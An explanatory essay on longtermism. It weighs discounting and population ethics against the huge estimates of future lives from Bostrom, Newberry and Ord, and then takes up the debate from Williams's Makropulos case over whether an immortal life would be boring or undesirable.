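# The value of a long, flourishing future and the cost of securing it

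## What is being compared, and how the future can be counted

Philosophers and economists have long argued about how much people alive today should give up for people who may live later. The broadest question is whether what humanity's whole future could contain justifies sacrifices now to secure it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief concern, or the chief concern, in deciding what to do now. Some critics doubt that anyone can foresee such effects, and others see no loss when possible people never come to exist.

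Most work on the question uses particular cases: calculations, thought experiments, economic models and surveys. These cover first how much the future could hold, then how good it would be for the people in it, and finally what it is worth paying for.

A government or a donor can at most change the probability of a long future. Such a change is usually valued by its effect on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of how economists and philosophers weigh future benefits, Greaves adopts this method as the standard one but notes that some theorists reject it, especially where the uncertainty is deep.

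Existential risk here means the probability of an event that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse that left some survivors would also qualify if nobody could ever rebuild.

### Whose welfare, and what welfare is

How bad extinction would be depends on whether anything is lost when people never come to exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so extra happy lives add value. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1907) concluded that population growth is desirable up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, even if the average falls along the way. Ten million people with an average of 6 units of happiness have 60 million units in total, while fifteen million with an average of 5 have 75 million,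 so on this view the larger, less happy population is better. The total view counts extinction as a loss only if life on average contains more pleasure than pain. Sidgwick assumed that it does, and offered as evidence that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils.

On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating happy people adds no value in itself. The view is attractive because someone who never exists does not miss anything. Its best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem, which arises because present choices change who comes into existence. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, and a large change in policy alters the timing of so many meetings and conceptions that after a few generations the population is made up of different people. Suppose a country runs down its resources, and its inhabitants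 two centuries later lead poorer lives that are still worth living. Had the country saved, other, richer people would have existed instead of them. The policy has therefore left no particular person worse off, and a strict person-affecting view gives no ground for complaint.

Many people find that hard to accept. But the problem does not establish the total view either, since someone can prefer a better-off population to a worse-off one of the same size and still see no value in adding people. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) instead argues in *Staking our future* that, for a parent who could wait to conceive a child, waiting might be better without being obligatory. This distinction between what is better and what is obligatory also matters in the later discussion of time.

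Either view needs an account of what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Sidgwick, a hedonist, granted that people live more happily when they pursue truth, freedom or beauty for their own sakes. But he thought we need a final measure to weigh truth against beauty and to decide how much suffering either can justify, and he could find no systematic measure other than happiness. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not it pleases her. Objective-goods theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

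The three theories mostly imply similar judgments of ordinary lives but different judgments of strange ones. If a machine keeps a person in constant bliss while she believes falsehoods about everything around her, a hedonist must call her life excellent and an objective-goods theorist must call it poor. A desire theorist's judgment depends on whether she wanted that life. A very long or very rich future might contain a great many such lives, so the choice of theory can greatly change the estimated value of that future even if it makes little difference to a health budget.

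Resources are a poor measure of welfare on any of these theories, because income has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit does less good than the one before. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) gave an illustrative scale on which raising a family's income from £150 to £200 a year adds one unit of utility, as does raising it from £2,000 to £5,000. He named the top of the scale Bliss and set it at £5,000 a year.

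### Does it matter when a benefit comes?

Economists give later benefits less weight than earlier ones for several reasons, and most of the confusion about discounting comes from conflating them. If people in 2126 are richer than people today, an extra pound will benefit them less because of diminishing marginal utility. If they may not be there to receive it, the benefit is less probable, which expected value already takes into account. Pure time preference, by contrast, gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, even when the benefit is certain and the recipient no richer. The philosopher John Broome, in *Discounting the Future*, defines it as discounting well-being itself.

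Economists usually combine pure time preference and growth in the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg. Here r is the rate at which a planner should discount future consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Greaves reports that Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%, while William Nordhaus in 2008 used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives r = 5%. A pound of benefit a century away is worth about 25 pence now at Stern's rate and less than one penny at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate almost entirely to this difference in discount rates.

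When the benefit is a life rather than a sum of money, the growth term drops out, because a person's life does not matter less when she is well off. Apart from uncertainty, only δ remains, and even a small δ has a very large effect over long periods. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a life today. At 2%, a rate the economist Martin Weitzman used in 2007, it counts for about 1/20,000. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that comparisons between permanent changes to humanity's prospects, including extinction, are usually extremely sensitive to δ.

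The economist Robin Hanson has used compound growth to question whether anyone really cares about the distant future. The post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes him pointing out that 2% interest over 12,000 years multiplies wealth by more than 10^100. The full figure is nearer 10^103, so the expected return is still about 10^100 after he allows for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the recipients exist and get the money. Since hardly anyone is eager to invest on these terms, he doubts that people care about the recipients at all.

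The arithmetic is right, but the inference is doubtful. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a sensible investor would not expect a 2% real return to last nearly that long. If it did, the rest of the economy would presumably have grown too, and the gift would go to people with almost no use for it. Besides, how people use their savings is evidence of what they care about, but it doesn't settle whether a later life is worth less than an earlier one.

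On that question Sidgwick was brief. From a universal point of view, he wrote, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness", and posterity's interests must concern a utilitarian as much as those of his contemporaries, except so far as effects on posterity, and its very existence, are less certain. Ramsey was ruder. He described the discounting of later enjoyments as "ethically indefensible" and put it down to weakness of imagination. (Three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing", a remark that survives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*.)

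Both men appealed to impartiality, and someone who is not moved by it will want a further argument. Greaves reports one by the economist Tyler Cowen that starts from a weaker premise. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else is affected either way. The later life seems clearly the better outcome, but with a positive rate of pure time preference it can count as worse. Another argument, from the essay *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) on the blog Crooked Timber, relies on the fact that generations overlap. At a pure rate of 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts for twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren. Many of those grandchildren are alive now, and few defenders of discounting would tell them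 that their welfare counts for less.

The first argument on the other side is that impartiality would require people to save too much. Under Ramsey's rule, the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal the gap between present utility and Bliss. On his scale, a family with £500 a year should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives the family 3 units of utility, which is 5 short of Bliss. Another pound of spending would add about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 equals the gap of 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow later calculated that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a zero discount rate on future well-being would have people save over two thirds of their income, and he thought this too much to ask of anyone.

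Other economists answer that Arrow's result depends on his assumptions, and that faster technical progress or more steeply diminishing utility lowers the saving rate. The objection is also weaker against spending to prevent extinction than against saving in general. Heavy saving looks perverse because poorer people give to their richer descendants, but preventing extinction does not raise the incomes of descendants who would have existed anyway.

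One defence of a positive δ appeals to partiality rather than to the cost of securing the future. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise put its near descendants ahead of remote ones. In a talk titled *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen recalls that Stern, who opposes high discount rates, called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ "that has some traction". In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) defends a version he calls discounting for kinship. He answers objections from the philosopher Derek Parfit and concedes that the approach has several apparent limitations, but argues that these largely disappear when the decision belongs to the global community as a whole, as with climate change.

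Parfit, Cowen and others reply that a claim about value does not settle what people owe. One can hold that a life in 2526 is worth exactly as much as a life today and also that people today may favour themselves and their children. That seems the better way to put it. Kinship is a reason to limit what the present generation owes, and many people already accept it in their own families, but it does not make the later life worth 1/145 of the earlier one.

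A more technical worry is that if humanity lasts forever, undiscounted welfare may add up to infinity whatever anyone does, so sums cannot rank the options. Some economists adopt a positive δ for this reason. Greaves thinks the most powerful practical reply may come from the economist Partha Dasgupta, who argues that an arbitrarily small rate would solve the problem, so the problem is no reason to choose 1%.

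### Two ways to spend the same money

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Option A saves 1,000 people now. Option B lowers the chance of extinction in the near future by 1 in 100 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, B saves 82 of them in expectation.

On the person-affecting view, A is better by about twelve to one. Future generations do not change this, because they will exist only if extinction is avoided and so are not among the people who will exist anyway.

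On the total view, the lives that extinction would prevent also count. If there are F of them, each worth as much as a life saved today, B wins when (8.2 billion + F) ÷ 100 million is greater than 1,000, or when F is more than about 92 billion. At a steady 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in roughly 700 years. The number is far smaller than the populations that writers on *Astronomical waste* think the accessible universe could support. The threshold depends on the quality of future lives. If the average future life is half as good as a life saved today, F must be more than about 184 billion. If future lives would be bad on balance, no number of them would make B win.

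A pure time preference of 1% a year reverses the result. Each year's births then count for about 1% less than the previous year's, so 130 million births a year, continuing forever, count for only as much as 13 billion present lives. A therefore wins even on the total view, however long humanity continues with that many births a year. B wins only if the time preference is below about 0.14% a year.

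A continuing risk of extinction has the same effect on the sum as discounting welfare. If humanity gets past the present threat and then faces a 1% chance of extinction every year, the expected number of future births is again about 13 billion. Someone who gives every life equal weight, whenever it is lived, could therefore still choose Option A because they think the future is unlikely to be long.

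## Bostrom's count of the lives a supercluster could hold

In *Astronomical waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. On his lowest estimate, a fully settled supercluster would add 92 billion lives, the number at which Option B overtakes Option A, in less than a hundredth of a second.

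Bostrom presented his figures as the loss caused by delay. Stars now shine on empty space, and their energy goes to waste until an advanced civilisation uses it to support people. An entry on *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands at all, which is a different and far larger quantity.

His main estimate is for simulated people. He took the supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars. For the computing power available from each star he used a figure of 10^42 operations per second, which supposes a planet-sized computer built with molecular nanotechnology. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less, and thought that simulating a convincing environment would add little to this. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

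10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

Many people doubt that a simulated brain would be a person, so Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. He supposed that about 10^10 of them could live around an average star. That gives 10^23 people in the supercluster and a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second. Bostrom did not derive the figure of 10^10, which is somewhat above the Earth's present population. He thought the exact numbers unimportant so long as they were huge.

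### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about whether the supercluster is settled than about when. By his estimates, settling it one second earlier would add at least ten trillion lives, which seems a reason to hurry, but never settling it would be far worse than settling it late.

Suppose that a civilisation survives with probability p, and that if it survives it has T years with a constant number of people. Its expected future is pT. If it accepts a delay of D years in return for one more percentage point of survival, its expected future becomes (p + 0.01)(T − D). The two are equal when

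D = 0.01T ÷ (p + 0.01).

With a future of a billion years, D is 10 million years if p is 99% and about 20 million if p is 50%. Bostrom did not show this calculation, but he gave the result as "over 10 million years" and based it on galaxies lasting for billions of years.

The number of people cancels out of the equation, so the answer is the same for 10^38 simulated minds as for 8 billion people on Earth if the future is equally long. This explains why Bostrom could be relaxed about his estimates, but it also makes the figure of 10 million years depend heavily on T. For a civilisation that could last only 10,000 years, a percentage point of survival is worth between one and two centuries of delay at the same values of p.

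People today can probably change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, about as much as Option B gains by lowering the chance of extinction. Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He gave different advice to utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view, because they must also consider whether people alive now will survive to benefit. He returned to that question in 2026.

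### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most lives are already worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide minimally good conditions. He did not discuss whether it would choose to provide them, and a regime that wanted obedient or suffering minds could create just as many.

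The argument does not require hedonism. Bostrom allowed that welfare might include meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. He then relaxed this condition by supposing that part of a future's value might come from diversity, to which each additional person adds less. He argued that the loss from delay would still be enormous if some other significant part of the value kept growing with the number of people. That seems right for mixed views, but it does not help if total value has a ceiling, a possibility central to William MacAskill's later work.

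Bostrom also wrote that the argument could accommodate "some degree of time-discounting", but the degree must be tiny. Light takes about 50 million years to reach the Virgo Cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. Over that time, a pure time preference of only 0.001% a year would divide the value of a life by about 10^217. Discounting would therefore remove nearly all the value of the supercluster, though some of the value of expansion would remain because settlers could reach nearby stars much sooner.

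Discounting also undermines the preference for safety. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year lowers its present value by about 1%. If survival is already likely, raising its probability by one percentage point is then worth a delay of roughly one year instead of 10 million, so someone who discounts at this rate could reasonably choose speed over safety.

Bostrom was fairly cautious about the feasibility of settlement. He assumed technologies that engineers had at least outlined, and he left simulated minds out of his lower estimate. He also limited himself to one supercluster, partly because another civilisation is more likely to have already reached part of a larger region. But he did not work through a future in which nobody leaves the Solar System.

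### Later counts

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where one of his models implies that 10^32 humans of normal lifespan could live, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Number of future people*. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he gave a figure of at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 with digital minds. *How big is the cosmic endowment* explains that for the biological figure he assumed that a tenth of the reachable stars have a habitable planet and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years.

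In *How many lives does the future hold?*, the philosopher Toby Newberry (2021) objected that Bostrom had counted how many people could exist, whereas decisions should be based on the expected number. He made separate estimates for a humanity confined to the Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way and the reachable universe, and then asked how likely each was.

The table compares the main figures, counting a century as one lifetime. We added the billion years in the first two rows so that Bostrom's rates of loss can be compared with the later totals.

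| Estimate | People at one time | Duration | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical waste*, biological | 10^23 | 1 billion years | 10^30 |
| *Astronomical waste*, simulated | 10^38 | 1 billion years | 10^45 |
| *Superintelligence*, biological | 10^28 | 1 billion years | 10^35 |
| Newberry, Earth only | 10^10 | 1 million years | 10^14 |
| Newberry, Solar System, biological | 10^19 | 2.5 billion years | 10^27 |
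| Newberry, reachable universe, biological | 10^35 | 2.5 trillion years | 10^45 |
| Newberry, reachable universe, digital | 10^44 | 2.5 trillion years | 10^54 |

Much of the spread comes from the region and the duration. The reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, and Newberry let civilisation continue until about the time when new stars stop forming, some ten trillion years from now. (He halved the average to allow for the chance that the vacuum of space is unstable and collapses first.)

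The number of people per star varies just as much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed an average of 10^8. Newberry's figure is 2 × 10^19. He multiplied a conservative 11 billion people for the Earth by two billion, roughly the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. These people would live mostly in artificial habitats. For the same kind of settlement, *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives a minimum of 10 trillion people per star, two million times fewer, but adds that the true limit is probably many orders of magnitude higher.

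The estimates agree more closely about digital minds. Newberry assumed that a digital mind would use 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1% of a star's output could go to running such minds. That allows about 10^23 per star. Bostrom's figures for computing power imply 10^25 per star, and if those minds shared the whole output of a star like the Sun, each would have about 40 watts. The two estimates therefore imply similar energy use per mind, though they were reached by different routes. Neither calculation shows whether such minds would be conscious.

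Newberry's overall estimate was 10^30 expected lives. He also gave 10^28 for an extremely sceptical reader, who allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. He warned that his working draft probably contained errors, and both the galactic and the sceptical figures are wrong. Multiplying his Solar System population by 10^11 stars gives about 10^30 people for the Milky Way, but he has 10^25. By his own method, his biological figures for the galaxy and beyond are therefore more than 100,000 times too low. The sceptical reader's estimate is too high, because its inputs multiply to something nearer 10^23.

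A more serious problem is that the overall estimate of 10^30 expected lives conflicts with Newberry's argument that each of his scenarios deserves a non-negligible probability. For the expected number to be that low, the probability of the 10^54 future must be below 1 in 10^24. Anyone who gives that future even a one-in-a-million chance must expect at least 10^48 lives, and the smaller scenarios then make almost no difference. An expected count of this kind depends mostly on the largest future its author does not rule out, which is awkward for people who distrust decisions based on tiny probabilities.

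The Earth-only estimate avoids this difficulty. At 10^14 lives, it is about a thousand times the 92 billion that Option B needs. Its weak point is the assumption that humanity will last a million years, which Newberry based on natural extinction rates and the lifespans of other mammal species. He reported that most estimates of the risk of human extinction over the next century fall between 1% and 20%, with most of the risk coming from dangers that humans create. But he argued that these dangers can take away a million years at most, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions.

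This works only if there is a reasonable chance that the risk will fall and stay low. If it remained at 10% a century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries and 110 billion more lives, only just enough to favor Option B. At 20% a century, it could expect about 55 billion, and Option A would be better. The disagreement about future risk therefore matters more to this choice than whether people ever settle other galaxies.

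### How much of the universe is within reach

The expansion of space limits how far settlement could spread. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, so even a signal sent now at the speed of light would never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The reachable galaxies are less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

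A civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light could travel only a tenth as far in each direction and reach a thousandth as much matter. Ships slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light might never escape the Milky Way. Even fast ships would have to keep working for millions of years between groups of galaxies, then slow down and build when they arrived. Ord thought such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans, which is a reason to doubt the counts of biological lives in distant galaxies more than the counts of digital lives.

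About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, a loss of one part in 5 billion. Ord calculated that losing 1% of the reachable volume would take about 50 million years. A billion years of delay would lose about 20%, and after 150 billion years only the Milky Way's small group would remain. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" because the yearly loss is so small. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved the chance of survival by more than one part in 5 billion.

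Bostrom was counting a different loss, the starlight that nobody uses. But stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Ord observed that if a civilisation could exploit this or something similar, the starlight lost before the civilisation arrived would be insignificant. In that case most of the energy would still be available, and Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives lost per second of delay would be far too high.

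Delay might even help simulated minds. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. In 500 billion years the background temperature will be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting would bring this benefit, and hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible to build. Ord treated the result only as an upper bound.

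All these limits depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it accelerated faster than the standard model predicts, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart. A civilisation in that universe would have limited time and could lose much more by delaying.

### Whether faster progress also brings the end closer

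In estimating the loss from delay, Bostrom assumes that arriving a year earlier means having an extra year. Ord questioned this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagined a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all one year ahead of where they would have been, and asked what humanity would gain over its whole history.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* models the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time. Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 units at the end of history. Advancing progress by a year means skipping one year at the present level. If history ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out, humanity gets an extra year at the final level and gains 9 units. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps because someone eventually invents a weapon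 that kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity gets no extra year and loses 1 unit. Ord compared this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better.

In this example, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation if the chance of a fixed end is above 10%. He did not claim that progress is bad, and he thought this kind of reasoning might well rescue the case for it. He objected that historians and economists hardly ever ask what will end humanity, although even whether progress is good or bad depends on the answer.

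The same calculation gives a very different threshold for Bostrom's supercluster. With 10^23 people alive, its population would be about 10^13 times today's. On the total view, an earlier start is therefore good in expectation if there is more than about a 1 in 10^13 chance that a settled supercluster will last until some fixed end. Ord's objection does little to undermine the claim that speed has positive value, at least for someone willing to act on such small chances. It does reduce that value, because each second of delay loses Bostrom's full 10^13 lives only if an external deadline is certain.

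In both arguments, the effect of progress on extinction risk matters most. Gaining a year adds at most about a billionth to a billion-year future, so if the faster route raises the chance of extinction by more than about one in a billion, it does more harm than good.

Faster progress could also lower the risk. Ord distinguished dangers that come with a particular step, such as inventing a weapon, from dangers that last as long as humanity remains in a certain condition. Faster progress brings a dangerous invention sooner without making it safer, but it shortens the time spent in a dangerous condition. If humanity now runs a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until better technology or institutions remove the danger, removing it a year sooner raises the chance of survival by about 0.1%. In a billion-year future, that gain would make up for about a million years of delay.

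Ord was sceptical that progress as a whole works this way. The natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so progress can't reduce it by much. Even a small reduction matters by Bostrom's standard, since removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is worth about 10,000 years of delay. But progress also seems to have introduced human-made risks that are probably much greater. Nuclear weapons, for example, came from the same scientific and economic progress that a general speed-up would advance. Ord therefore suggested advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, perhaps putting moral and institutional progress first and delaying some scientific and economic progress.

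## The bored immortal: Williams on Elina Makropulos

The estimates of how many people could live in the future assume lifetimes of about a century. A civilisation that could settle other galaxies might also be able to stop people from ageing, and many would welcome that. In *The Makropulos case* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams left aside whether people are immortal and argued that an endless life would be a misfortune.

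His example comes from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos is the daughter of a physician at the court of a sixteenth-century emperor. Her father tries out an elixir of life on her, and it keeps her at the same age for 300 years. At the time of the play she is 342 and has lived under a string of names. Nothing gives her any joy. Singing and silence, she says, are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. (Williams has her stay at 42. In some versions of the play she is 37, as Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, note in their survey of the debate.)

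Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will go on living. For example, someone who wants to die may still want water or pain relief in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as the desire to see one's children grow up or to finish a novel, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought death is bad because it thwarts categorical desires, as Fischer (2022) explains in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life*. Death is not bad in this way for a person who has no categorical desires left, and Williams believed that anyone who lived long enough would reach that point.

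### The dilemma

Pereira and Timmerman reconstruct the argument in several steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Every categorical desire runs out in time, because the person either satisfies it or loses interest.
2. Anyone who lives long enough will therefore either have no categorical desires left, and be intolerably bored, or acquire entirely new ones.
3. If she is bored in this way, she has no reason to go on living.
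4. If she acquires entirely new desires, she has no reason now to want that later life.
5. So nobody now has a reason to live beyond the point at which her present categorical desires run out.

Williams thought Elina was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. New things kept happening in the world, but a person of settled character can care about only some of them.

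Changing her character might have relieved Elina's boredom, but Williams thought an endless life is worth wanting only if it is clearly she who lives it. He doubted that a series of lives with different characters and projects would meet this condition. He also questioned whether such a series could be "an object of hope to one who did not want to die", even if she remained the same person throughout.

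An example by the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes this doubt easier to share. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, probably happy ones, but it would also change her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, lose touch with her closest friends and work on projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. The philosopher Ben Bradley distrusts that reaction, arguing that if the same person survives, it makes no difference to her interests whether her character stays the same.

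### Do all projects run out?

In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reply that many projects have no natural end. Someone who sets out to read every interesting novel will find, when she finishes her list, that people have written more. Someone who wants to cure diseases will probably always have new ones to work on. They suspect that Williams and his allies think of projects as books in a very large library that never buys another book. (Whether the supply of new activities is in fact limited is the subject of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Fun Theory.)

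The philosopher Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, thinks that a project can lose its appeal without ever being complete. After seeing billions of great works of art, he says, a person would still find some she hadn't seen, but they would not be new "in a way that can still engage you afresh". Pereira and Timmerman object that this requires a threshold beyond which satisfying a desire again adds nothing, and that there seems to be no principled way to say how fast the value falls. This objection is weak, since people do tire of things at no predictable rate. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin make the better objection that friendship doesn't seem to work like this. It would be very odd to say that one has had many friends and got what there is to get out of them, because friends don't mainly give us information or novelty.

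Fischer had earlier distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A person may want to climb Everest only once, but she can enjoy a favourite song for decades if she does not play it all day. A summary of his 1994 essay, posted on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), stresses this need to space pleasures out. If repeatable pleasures stay enjoyable when spaced out, an endless life could contain endlessly many of them.

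But an enduring pleasure may not be a reason to stay alive. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. The desire for water, however, is a standard example of a conditional desire, and even Elina could presumably enjoy a glass. Fischer needs repeatable pleasures that a person would go on living for. Music and love are much better candidates, and if either can last, not every categorical desire runs out.

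The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski argued that a life could keep its meaning through periods without categorical desires, because some of these desires can revive. In *Immortality and boredom* (2009), Burley disputed the thought experiments Wisnewski relied on. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley concluded that neither side of the wider debate has firm grounds for its claims, which seems fair because nobody has observed a human being live even 150 years.

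### Must a very long life be boring?

Christopher Belshaw points out that a person who has done everything she wanted to do will be bored by those things only if she remembers them. Someone who sees *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is bored partly because she can recall the other nineteen performances in some detail. Immortals with memories no better than ours could forget books and read them again with pleasure.

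Roy Perrett finds the prospect of an endless life of forgetting "nauseating". He argues that a goal in such a life either can never be reached or has already been reached infinitely many times, and that neither gives life value. But this argument depends on the life being literally endless, since a woman who reads a novel at 200, forgets it and rereads it at 900 has read it only twice.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a more general condition. Repetition can readily explain why someone is tired of one play or one job, but Williams's argument depends on habitual boredom, in which nothing interests Elina. Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue, from what they consider a psychologically realistic account of how boredom forms, that he gave no persuasive reason to think immortals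 would inevitably suffer from habitual boredom.

Thaddeus Metz accepts for the sake of argument that an immortal would be bored, and asks why boredom should leave a person without a reason to live. If Mother Teresa had been bored by every moment of her work with the sick, he says, her life would still have been meaningful because she helped so many people. It is less clear that such a life would have been good for her. The example shows that someone may have a reason to go on living for the sake of others, but Williams was mainly asking whether a person could want to go on living for her own sake.

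### Would the later person be a stranger?

Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope, whose threads overlap although none runs its whole length. A person's projects may overlap in the same way. A woman might have no project at 1,000 that she had at 30, even though she never replaced more than a few at a time. This gradual change in an immortal's life is quite unlike McMahan's treatment, which changes everything at once.

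Gradual change does not remove the worry altogether. Marya Schechtman argued in 2001 that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly, and someone who expects to become a fanatic by small steps may dread it more than a sudden change. But that dread is about becoming a fanatic, and it does not count against becoming a person with different and better interests.

David Benatar's objection is more damaging. Small children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults, and might find those desires baffling if someone explained them. If that difference removed the reason to want the later life, a child would have no reason to want to grow up. One could answer that she is permitted to go on living but has no positive reason to. Pereira and Timmerman find that almost as hard to believe, and add that anyone who gives this answer must give up Williams's conclusion, because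 an adult would then be permitted to choose immortality too.

Williams's dilemma is much weaker for an immortal whose character changes. The change from childhood to adulthood is about as large as any he described, and nearly everyone thinks it worth living through.

### Is immortality a bad bet?

In a 2017 partial defence of Williams, Gorman concedes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but argues that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. Such a person would need at least one desire that never ran out and never became dull. She would also have to find it worthwhile to work on projects she had already pursued and forgotten. She could find out whether she met these conditions only by living far longer than anyone has. David Beglin adds that in an endless life each project might matter less because there would be so many.

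Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is also risky, since it might mean missing infinite goodness, and that someone who maximises expected value is at least permitted to choose immortality. This is not very helpful, because if there is some probability of infinite happiness and some probability of infinite misery, the expected value is undefined.

A simpler reply is that the choice need not be permanent. Elina lived for three centuries, grew bored and stopped taking the elixir. Someone with the same option risks a period of boredom, perhaps a long one, but not an eternity of it. Williams himself wrote that death "tends to be either too early or too late". His argument is a good reason not to force anyone to live forever, but it doesn't support the view that 80 years is about the right length for a life.

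### Scheffler on why values need a limited life

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler also thinks that people need to die, but for a different reason. According to a post by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he objects that Williams's arguments and examples are not really about immortality and would have much wider significance if persuasive. Mortals, after all, can also run out of things to live for.

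Scheffler argues that people would not value things as they do if their time were unlimited. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this to John Rawls's idea that questions of justice arise only where there is moderate scarcity. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argued that an immortal life would have no stages such as middle age, which get their meaning from their place between birth and death. Immortals would also have much less use for ideas such as danger and safety, which depend on the risk of death, and little need to decide what is most worth doing, since they would face no final deadline. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler adds that it is reasonable to fear death, even though people need death to stay confident in the value of what they do.

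His immortals cannot die under any circumstances. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this true immortality and distinguish it from medical immortality, which protects people only against disease and ageing. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a medically immortal person would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk were the same every year, about 84% of people would live to 1,000, but only about 1 in 6,000 would live to 50,000. Medically immortal people would therefore have plenty of time, but they could not assume that they would always have more.

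Even that much time might weaken their motivation, but Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin observe that people today live much longer than people did 150 years ago and do not seem to have lost interest in their projects. This is weak evidence, because much of the increase in average lifespan came from fewer childhood deaths, and a life of 5,775 years is about seventy times as long as one of 80.

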